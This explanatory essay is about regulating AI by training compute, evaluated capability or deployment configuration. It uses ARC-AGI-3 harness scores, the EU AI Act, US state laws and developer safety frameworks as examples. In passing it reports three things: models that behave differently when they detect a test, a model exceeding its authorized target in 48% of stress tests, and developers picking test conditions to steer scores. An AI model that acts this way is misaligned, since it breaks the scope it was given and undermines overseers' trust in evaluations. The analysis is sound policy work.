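# Classifying AI systems by evaluated capability rather than deployed configuration

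## What is being classified, and how can the tested system differ from the deployed one?

Classifying an AI system means putting it in a category that carries duties or limits, such as extra testing, protection against theft, restrictions on sale, or a ban. Legislatures do this in statutes, companies do it in their own safety policies, and diplomats could do it in a treaty. The usual bases for classification are the amount of computation used to train the system, the most it can do in tests, and the form in which a company offers it to users. These can put the same AI in different categories, because what a trained network can do depends on the software, tools and restrictions that people put around it.

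A result from September 2026 shows how far apart the answers can be. On 3 September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI benchmarks, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trying moves, and the score measures performance against a human baseline. The model was tested with two harnesses, which are the software surrounding a model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. "Reasoning effort" in the table is a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

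| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

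The harnesses differ in what Astra keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes Astra chose to write down. The Provider Adapter preserves the reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and shortens long conversations (compaction) so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The model itself did not change between the runs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out.

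Suppose a regulator had imposed duties on every system that scored above 80% on this benchmark. All six Standard runs fall below that threshold, and all six Provider Adapter runs fall above it. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter run beats the best Standard run by 34 points. The regulator would have put the same weights in two categories, though neither score would have been a mistake. ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The Standard harness allows comparison by giving every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter indicates how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. A rule that sets only an 80% threshold doesn't specify which harness to use.

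### The model and what surrounds it

From here on, a *model* means a set of weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. The *configuration* is everything someone sets up around the weights to run them: tools, supporting software, the computing budget, safeguards and the list of people with access. A *system* is a model in a configuration. For example, GPT-6 Astra is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI builds around models, with a chat window, filters and web access.

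A *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the part of the configuration that lets a model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. *Safeguards* restrict what users obtain from a model: refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on access. Refusal training alters the model's weights, whereas filters and monitoring are separate from the weights and an operator can switch them off.

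Developers train a model in stages. A large first run on text, images or other data produces a base model. *Post-training* is any later training, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations across all stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Post-training changes the model's weights, so strictly speaking each round produces a new model, although companies often keep the old product name.

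### Where the tested and the deployed system part ways

Most plainly, the tested and deployed systems can have different weights. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, critics accused Meta in 2025 of publishing Llama 4 scores that came from an internal build rather than the released version. A mismatch can also arise without any intent to mislead. TNW also cites Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who says that the checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), the harness and the grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch.

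The tested and deployed systems can also differ in their tools. ARC Prize's testing policy leaves code execution and web search off by default, while many products built on the same models have both. Web search is off because a search could leak unpublished test problems onto the web. When ARC Prize ran Astra in a separate harness with a sandbox for running code, the model wrote a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added one program for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize regards results from that set-up as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

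A scaffold can make the tested system weaker than the deployed one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of July 2026 discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after each action. The harness also dropped the oldest entries in a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old entries, the score rose to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so the official test measured a different configuration from the one users of those products had. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but the later ARC Prize runs on Astra support the same conclusion.

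Third parties also build scaffolds, including after a model's release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In August 2026, NVIDIA claimed 100% for the same model inside its own agent system. The two scores are not directly comparable, because NVIDIA's claim covers only the public games. Still, NVIDIA changed the configuration without needing Anthropic to change the weights.

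A model may have more or less computing power available in a test than in the deployed product. TNW reports that after launch OpenAI raised Sol's published score on ExploitBench, a test of building software exploits, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher score reflects a reasoning level OpenAI does not sell. By contrast, ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning level because the testing window was short. Usage limits also change between releases. Google raised the maximum output of its Gemini 4 Argon model from 64,000 to one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

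Testers often remove safeguards to see how a model behaves without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model, faced with a very hard or impossible task, goes beyond the target it is authorized to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards". That figure applies to the model under test conditions and does not show how often the deployed product would do the same.

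Developers may also give different users different access. Business Standard reports that OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first and to ordinary subscribers later, and kept the most dangerous cybersecurity abilities for a small group of vetted users. Google released Argon first to trusted cyber defenders while it was still adjusting the guardrails. Anthropic went further and gave a pair of releases separate names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In such cases there are several deployed systems, so a rule that refers to "the deployed system" has to specify which one.

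After the test, further training by the developer or a *downstream modifier* may change the model's weights. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who changes a model, for instance by fine-tuning a downloaded copy. The old score then applies to weights that nobody is running any more. Even if nothing on this list changes, a gap may remain, because some models can distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports this finding from the International AI Safety Report.

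### Three bases for a category

Training compute serves as a proxy for capability. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, so duties can apply before anyone has run a test. The figure also doesn't depend on the harness. Astra's training compute, whatever the figure in OpenAI's records, is the same for all twelve runs in the table. This makes the measure stable, but it also means that the measure can't capture the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. This limitation matters more than it used to because a growing share of recent progress has come from post-training techniques and from compute used while the model is running.

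*Evaluated capability* is the best performance a model shows in a defined set of tests under stated conditions. A rule based on it sets a *capability threshold*, the level at which added duties or limits begin. The rule is meant to track what anyone could get the model to do, including a thief who has copied the weights or a customer who has bypassed the filters. The test result depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and careless elicitation gives a strong model a low score.

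Classification by deployed configuration measures exposure, meaning what people with access can obtain today. It gives a developer credit for safeguards that work. Two versions of one model may fall into different categories, which is sensible if the version on general sale withholds dangerous help. However, the category holds only while the safeguards and access rules stay in place, and an operator can change a filter or an access list in an afternoon without retraining the model.

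The last two bases can lead to different classifications of Astra's cyber abilities. OpenAI says that Astra is the first model to cross the "Critical" threshold of its internal safety framework. A rule based on evaluated capability would put every copy of Astra in the category for such models, while one based on deployed configuration could include the version for vetted users but leave out the public version.

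### Evaluated capability as a maximum within a budget

It helps to write evaluated capability as a formula. Let *m* be a model, *c* a configuration, and *s(m, c)* the score that the model obtains in that configuration. Let *B* be a budget. Then

*E(m, B) = the maximum of s(m, c) over all configurations c that a tester can reach within B.*

Any single test gives one value of *s*, so, measurement error aside, it gives only a lower bound on *E*. Finding the maximum requires a search across settings, because the most expensive setting may not score highest. In the Standard runs, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and the most expensive of all twelve runs scored 35.2%. In the Provider Adapter runs, "high" scored above "max".

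If we treat ARC Prize's twelve runs as the only configurations that exist, we can see how *E* depends on the budget. A limit of $18,000 per run admits one of them, and *E* is 98.6%. At $19,000, *E* is 99.9%. If the rule allows only the Standard harness, *E* is 62.7% at both $30,000 and $50,000. At $10,000, the limit per run in ARC Prize's own testing policy, none of the twelve qualifies, so *E* cannot be calculated until someone runs a cheaper test.

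The budget should include the tester's working hours and prior knowledge of the problems, as well as money per run. The Decoder reports that researchers working with Duke University gave Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, a hand-crafted harness, and it scored 97.1% on a game they knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The skill in the first result came largely from the people who wrote the harness. Without a limit on this work, an engineer could solve every game in advance and store the answers in the scaffold, and the weakest model would score as high as the strongest. Classifying systems by their maximum score with no budget limit would therefore put nearly all of them in the top category, while a budget near zero would put nearly all of them in the bottom one. For the threshold to have a fixed meaning, the rule must state both the score and the budget.

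Choosing a budget means choosing which actors to worry about. A hobbyist with a subscription can reach some configurations, a company with a team of engineers can reach more, and an intelligence service with stolen weights can reach more still. A rule must also state whether the tester may switch safeguards off and whether further training counts. The formula holds the weights fixed, so including fine-tuning means letting *m* vary as well and counting the training against the same budget. *E* can rise over time even if nobody retrains the model, because people publish better scaffolds that bring more configurations within a given budget.

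### Classifying too low and too high

A rule classifies a model too low when it places the model below a line that the model would cross in a configuration people can actually use. A regulator who relied on the Standard harness and the 80% line would make this error with Astra if the aim were to cover what customers can do, since, as TNW notes, the Provider Adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. The developer benefits from lighter duties, at least until something goes wrong, while the harm falls mostly on outsiders. If the ability in question is breaking into computers, those harmed are the computers' owners, who had no part in choosing the test.

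Classifying a model too high means imposing duties on it when it reaches the threshold in no realistic configuration. Treating the 97.1% from the hand-crafted harness as a measure of Claude Opus 4.6's general ability would be an example. The developer is affected first, through compliance work and delay. Users are also affected when a useful product arrives late or not at all, including, in cybersecurity, defenders who want the tool to find flaws before attackers do. Regulators spend some of their limited staff time on models that did not require oversight.

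Each basis for classification can underrate or overrate a system. A compute threshold can miss a small model with excellent post-training and catch a large one that performs poorly. A capability test underrates a system when elicitation is poor and overrates it when the testing budget is extravagant. A rule based on deployment underrates a system when safeguards fail and overrates it when the official product description includes abilities that users can't access in practice.

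The party that runs the test may also have a stake in the result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers cited by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. A developer advertising a model wants a high score, but once crossing a threshold brings duties, the developer could use the same freedom to choose harness, reasoning level and budget to keep the score down.

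## Do present laws classify by training compute, by capability or by configuration?

The European Union's AI Act classifies the most advanced models by capability and treats training compute as the first sign that a model qualifies. It classifies a separate category of "high-risk" systems by the purpose people use them for. State laws in California and New York classify models by training compute, then use developers' revenue to determine which developers have the heavier duties. A developer's safeguards do not take a model out of its category under any of these laws, but they affect whether the developer has met its duties.

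### The European test

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and has a separate category for those "with systemic risk". A *provider* is the company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must produce certain documents, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model.

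Training compute helps define both groups. Under the "indicative criterion" in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model belongs to the wider group if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission also gives examples in which capability overrides the compute threshold. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the group if it can only transcribe speech well. If a model below the threshold can, exceptionally, perform many different tasks competently, it is included.

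The statute itself follows the same pattern for the class of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which someone must evaluate with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Under the next paragraph, the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities until someone disproves it. The law does not presume that a model below that figure lacks them.

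A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the weights) multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP, as does one with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion tokens. The two could differ in ability and would certainly differ in running cost, but they are at the same point on the Act's scale.

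The European Commission expects providers to estimate a large training run's total compute before it begins, since they reserve the hardware in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is below that threshold, the provider must keep tracking its compute use. For example, a company that planned for 9×10^24 FLOP and then decides to extend the run to 1.1×10^25 must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold.

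### How a provider can rebut the presumption

*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, allows a provider to submit arguments with its notification to show that the model, "exceptionally" and "due to its specific characteristics", presents no systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. The provider can support this with benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, with forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis that extrapolates from smaller training runs.

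The burden of proof lies with the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so the presumption is easier to rebut for a model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 5×10^26.

Filing an argument does not suspend any obligations. If the Commission rejects it, the provider has been under the full set of obligations since the model first met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the obligations end on the day the provider hears of the decision, but they can return if the facts change or the provider's information turns out to be misleading.

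In the formula for evaluated capability, the Act calls for *E* without fixing *B*, because neither Article 51 nor the guidelines name a benchmark, a harness or a testing budget. A company trying to keep GPT-6 Astra out of the class would naturally submit the 62.7% score from the plainer harness and withhold the 99.9%. The Commission has some protection because it "strongly" advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training methods, expected tool use and context length (the amount of text it can handle at once). Those details could reveal that a test configuration was poorer than the one customers will get. However, this advice covers what to put in a file and does not set a testing standard.

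### A level that moves with the most advanced models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission concludes from this that the required level of ability will change over time. In its questions and answers on the Act, it likewise links systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact.

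ARC-AGI-3 can illustrate the effect, although no one has proposed it as the legal measure. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it earlier in 2026, and Astra then scored more than double that on the Standard harness. A new model scoring 30% would have matched Opus 5 before Astra's release but fallen well short of the most advanced models afterward. This may seem odd to someone worried about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, because a model's ability to do harm does not shrink when a competitor releases a better one. The moving level makes more sense as a way to direct regulators' attention to models whose abilities nobody has yet had time to study.

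As companies spend more on training, the EU AI Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP catches more models that are far behind the most advanced ones. As training methods improve, developers can get close to the most advanced models with less compute. Legislators foresaw both problems. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time the Act entered into force. It adds that the threshold should change with technology and that benchmarks should supplement it. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

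It is less clear how an ageing model leaves the class. The Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification, and Article 52 lets the provider present arguments only at that point. A later reassessment procedure covers models that the Commission itself designated. Article 52 seems to offer no equivalent procedure to a provider whose model entered through the compute presumption and, three years later, is no longer among the most advanced.

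### Designation and the criteria of Annex XIII

The second route into the class is a decision by the Commission. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel that advises it, and it must find that the model has capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to those required by the first route. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output the model handles, its autonomy, and the tools it has access to.

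Some of these criteria describe a configuration or its market more than a set of weights. The number of users depends on price and distribution, and Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. An unremarkable model inside thousands of products could therefore qualify. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question and is one of a series of external studies written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The Centre's pool of experts also advised on how to categorise models when the Commission prepared its guidelines.

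The European class does not depend on capability alone, because deployment can bring a model into it through Annex XIII. The annex's criteria can also matter when a provider asks for reassessment, which it may do no earlier than six months after designation and only with "objective, detailed and new reasons".

The Act also uses designation to cover capable models trained with little compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best models. By the wording of Article 51, the model belongs in the class because it has high-impact capabilities. But the European Commission states in its guidelines that, until a delegated act adds other criteria, only compute triggers the duty to notify. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, with a separate compute threshold for companies that modify a model already in the class. The developer would therefore not have to notify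 the Commission, which would have to find the model by other means.

If compute overrates a model, the provider knows it, has the test results and has good reason to complain. A provider whose model is underrated also knows, but has no reason to say so. Correction then depends on the scientific panel or officials noticing the error, probably after release. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once it is on the market.

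### Why safeguards do not change the European category

Paragraph 40 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines states that mitigations "already or planned to be implemented" are not suitable grounds for excluding a model from the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model matches the most capable ones therefore cannot avoid the classification by arguing that filters block dangerous requests and only vetted customers can reach the full version. In the Commission's view, the model still poses systemic risks, which must still be assessed and mitigated. The provider may count the same safeguards towards its duty to mitigate under Article 55.

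Paragraph 40 is the clearest reason to describe the European rule as classification by capability, because the Commission considers what the model can do before it considers the safeguards. A classification by configuration would take the filters into account when classifying the model.

One practical argument for this order is that if filters could take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer be required to secure the weights or check that the filters work. An engineer could later loosen a filter without anyone having to assess the result.

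The form of release matters little for the same reason. The Act defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A provider who releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some documentation duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Commission's reading could still fail in court, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. The wording of Article 52 favours the Commission, since a filter that an operator runs on separate software is hard to describe as one of the model's "specific characteristics". Refusal training is a harder case because it alters the weights, so a provider could argue that the resulting caution is a characteristic of the model. However,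 the Commission's phrase covers all mitigations, and a model that declines to answer a question may still contain the knowledge needed to answer it.

A developer who leaves virology papers out of the training set may get a model that knows less virology, which is a real difference in capability. The Commission asks providers for details of data curation as evidence of capability, so a provider could raise this under the first kind of argument. It would probably not be enough by itself, because the test compares a model with the most advanced ones in general, and a model with a gap in one science could still match them elsewhere.

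A drawback of paragraph 40 is that a company with excellent safeguards faces the same classification as a careless competitor, and some of its duties will cover a product from which users can get little that is dangerous. The Commission softens this by asking for measures proportionate to the risks. A careful company should therefore have less left to do, but it must still document what it has done.

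### High-risk systems and intended use

Elsewhere, the Act classifies AI systems by use. The commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* describes two kinds of high-risk system. Some are built into products already covered by safety legislation, such as toys, cars and medical devices. Others stand alone and mainly threaten fundamental rights, such as tools for hiring, detecting exam fraud or predicting criminal offences.

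Training compute does not affect this classification, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. One model can also power systems in different categories. If a recruitment firm builds a tool for ranking candidates on a large language model, the tool is high-risk, but a publisher's use of the same model to suggest headlines is not on the list. The recruitment firm is responsible for its tool, and the model's provider is separately responsible for any systemic risks the model has.

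A July 2026 amendment shows how closely classification under this part of the Act depends on a system's function. AI in a regulated product no longer counts as a safety component if it is used only for purposes such as user assistance or quality control and its failure would not endanger health or safety. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists this among eleven changes. The amending law also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

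Classification by use suits harms that arise in a known setting, such as an unfair rejection for a job, but it works poorly for a model that can help people do thousands of things its developer never listed. The EU AI Act does not list them either, and the European Commission considers it "not feasible" to list precisely the capabilities and tasks that define a general-purpose model.

### The European rules in late 2026

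The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), did not change the classification rules for models. None of the eleven changes listed in the independent guide concerns Article 51 or 52, and in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 the presumption still begins at 10^25 FLOP. That text still refers to "indicators and benchmarks" without naming any. Capability is therefore the legal test under Article 51, but in practice compute decides nearly all classifications. The Commission's FAQ even calls the first route the "compute threshold condition".

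Providers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could use its enforcement powers only from 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes talks with companies, called technical compliance dialogues, as the first tool of choice. If talks fail, the AI Office (the Commission's unit for these rules) can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures against risks. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

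The power to access the model matters most for classification, because it could free officials from relying on the scores a provider chose to send. The details were still under discussion in mid-2026. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports on draft rules for evaluating models, including how the Commission would select independent experts.

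Companies that build products on someone else's model can now also complain to the European Commission, through a channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies see how a model behaves with real tools and customers, which a pre-release forecast can't show. The channel accepts complaints about breaches of providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, but not complaints that a provider should have notified its model under Article 52.

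If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model and may fine the company. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition. After a designation under Annex XIII, the duties apply only from the day the Commission informs the provider. Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date.

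### Why legislators chose compute, and the American state laws

Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. The European Commission wanted a criterion simple enough for the many companies that must work out whether the Act applies to them. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and providers can estimate it from the model's architecture or from the hardware. For the hardware method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the running time. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 10^25 operations. An inspector could compare such a claim with purchase records and electricity bills without running the model.

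The Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy". Compute doesn't measure efficiency, so if a new method reaches a given level of ability with a third of the compute, a model that would have needed 2×10^25 FLOP now needs about 7×10^24 and drops below the European threshold. The count in Recital 111 includes compute used to improve the model before deployment, such as for fine-tuning, but excludes the compute customers use to run it.

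American state laws also use compute thresholds, with fewer corrections for these weaknesses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with the same compute threshold and a second threshold of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments agreed with the governor then replaced the cost threshold with California's revenue threshold.

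Revenue is a measure of the company, and the capability of its models has no part in it. It spares small developers from rules that only a firm with a legal department could easily follow. It also means that two companies can train equally dangerous models and owe different duties. Neither the European presumption nor the class behind it contains such a line. Four invented models show how the laws diverge:

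| Model | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 8×10^24 FLOP, as capable as the best | Meets the legal test, but no presumption and no duty to notify; the Commission may designate it | Not a frontier model |
| 3×10^25 FLOP, far behind the best | Presumed to be in the class; the provider may rebut | Not a frontier model |
| 2×10^26 FLOP, as capable as the best; developer's revenue $200 million | Presumed to be in the class, with little prospect of rebuttal | Frontier model, but lighter duties for the developer |
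| 2×10^26 FLOP, as capable as the best; developer's revenue $20 billion; strong filters on the public version | Presumed to be in the class; the filters are no ground for leaving it | Frontier model, with full duties for the developer |

The first row shows the most serious problem if the aim is to classify by capability. California's definition has no equivalent of the European designation power, so a capable model trained with little compute stays outside it until the legislature changes the threshold. The second row shows that the European rule can cover a model that is less capable, although the provider has a remedy.

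SB 53 also addresses capability, but only after compute and revenue have determined which companies are large frontier developers. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute lets each developer choose those thresholds and decide what level of capability calls for stronger precautions.

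## How is one model classified when it is released with different safeguards?

SB 53 leaves developers to set the capability thresholds, and the largest developers had adopted their own before California passed the statute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all assign a level to a model mainly by what it can do without its usual safeguards, then use safeguards to decide who may have the model and in what form. In June 2026 the US government had to make the same decision about two Anthropic releases with identical weights, and it changed its decision twice in less than three weeks.

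### How developers assign a level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* attaches obligations to two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, this condition also applies during development, even if the company has no plan to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity, and neither mentions filters, refusals or the list of customers. The first is that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

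OpenAI's published cyber scores for Astra come from the configuration that vetted defenders get through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It has fewer restrictions than the default product but may still have had some safeguards. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While working on this set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built a series of exploits that ran commands on a computer once the browser had opened a prepared file.

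Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. A CB-2 model can replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon with that potential. Cyberattacks have two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques, while a Tier 2 model conducts whole operations by itself and develops new methods of attack.

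Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sets out which version each test used. Experts testing for weapons-related abilities mostly used a "helpful-only" version, an earlier snapshot without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The automated CB-2 tests used the final Mythos 5 because refusals did not lower its scores on them. All the reported cyber scores come from Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The helpful-only snapshot is strictly a different model from the final one because its weights differ. Anthropic expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare them directly.

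Anthropic's levels govern both release and security. For a CB-1 model, the company runs classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls who is exempt from them, pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and protects the weights against theft. Protecting the weights matters even before the model has any customers. The cyber tiers help determine which safeguards Anthropic must develop before broad release.

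Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The definition therefore doesn't take safeguards into account. The company runs "early warning" tests with their own alert thresholds, so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a level. A model that reaches a critical capability level needs stronger protection for its weights. Before releasing it externally, the company also reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2025 version extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the AI research levels.

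### When a developer cannot rule a level out

A test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not bring out its full ability. Some developers therefore use *precautionary classification*, assigning the higher level until they have good evidence that the model is below the threshold. They accept that they will sometimes classify a model too high because they want to avoid underestimating one.

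On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, although its evaluations were still preliminary. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation 25 days later. If it had waited for that confirmation before acting, its staff would have spent those weeks working with a Critical model under the older controls.

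Anthropic's CB-1 decision follows similar reasoning. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 crosses the threshold, and the automated tests gave mixed results. The model scored 0.56 on virology questions with images, against an expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. It fell well short of even the lower level of concern in a test of designing DNA that evades gene synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic classifies the model as CB-1 by default because there is no compelling evidence to the contrary.

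For CB-2, Anthropic used a different standard of proof. The most worrying result came from a planning exercise in which six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence for rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

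Six pairs are a small sample, and Anthropic also had contrary evidence. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found genuinely new, and it continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. The company concluded that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold but is "near the border". If it had required compelling evidence against CB-2, as it did for CB-1, it would probably have had to assign the higher level, so the choice of standard may have mattered as much as the data. That choice made less difference to ordinary users because Anthropic blocked most biology and chemistry requests in the public version.

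### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They have the same weights, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company gave them different names because of their safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, was for members of Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme that month.

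Fable's cyber safeguards use a probe to monitor the model's internal activity in all conversations. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Anthropic considers Fable's performance effectively the same as Mythos's.

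The two versions differ greatly on cyberattacks. In one system card test, a model has to turn known Firefox crashes into a working exploit. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.8, which handles such requests for Fable's users, succeeded in 8.8%. However, the safeguards missed 3 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and flagged the other 407 after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic gave Fable and Mythos the same capability levels, based on their underlying model. It treats that model as CB-1, judging that it falls short of CB-2, and places it in cyber Tier 1. Although the model was still in the lower cyber tier, Anthropic added cyber safeguards because of its strong test results.

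On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either version, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic shut off both versions for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. A legal analysis in the National Law Review describes it as an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person could use the models. The government published nothing about it in the Federal Register, where US agencies announce their rules.

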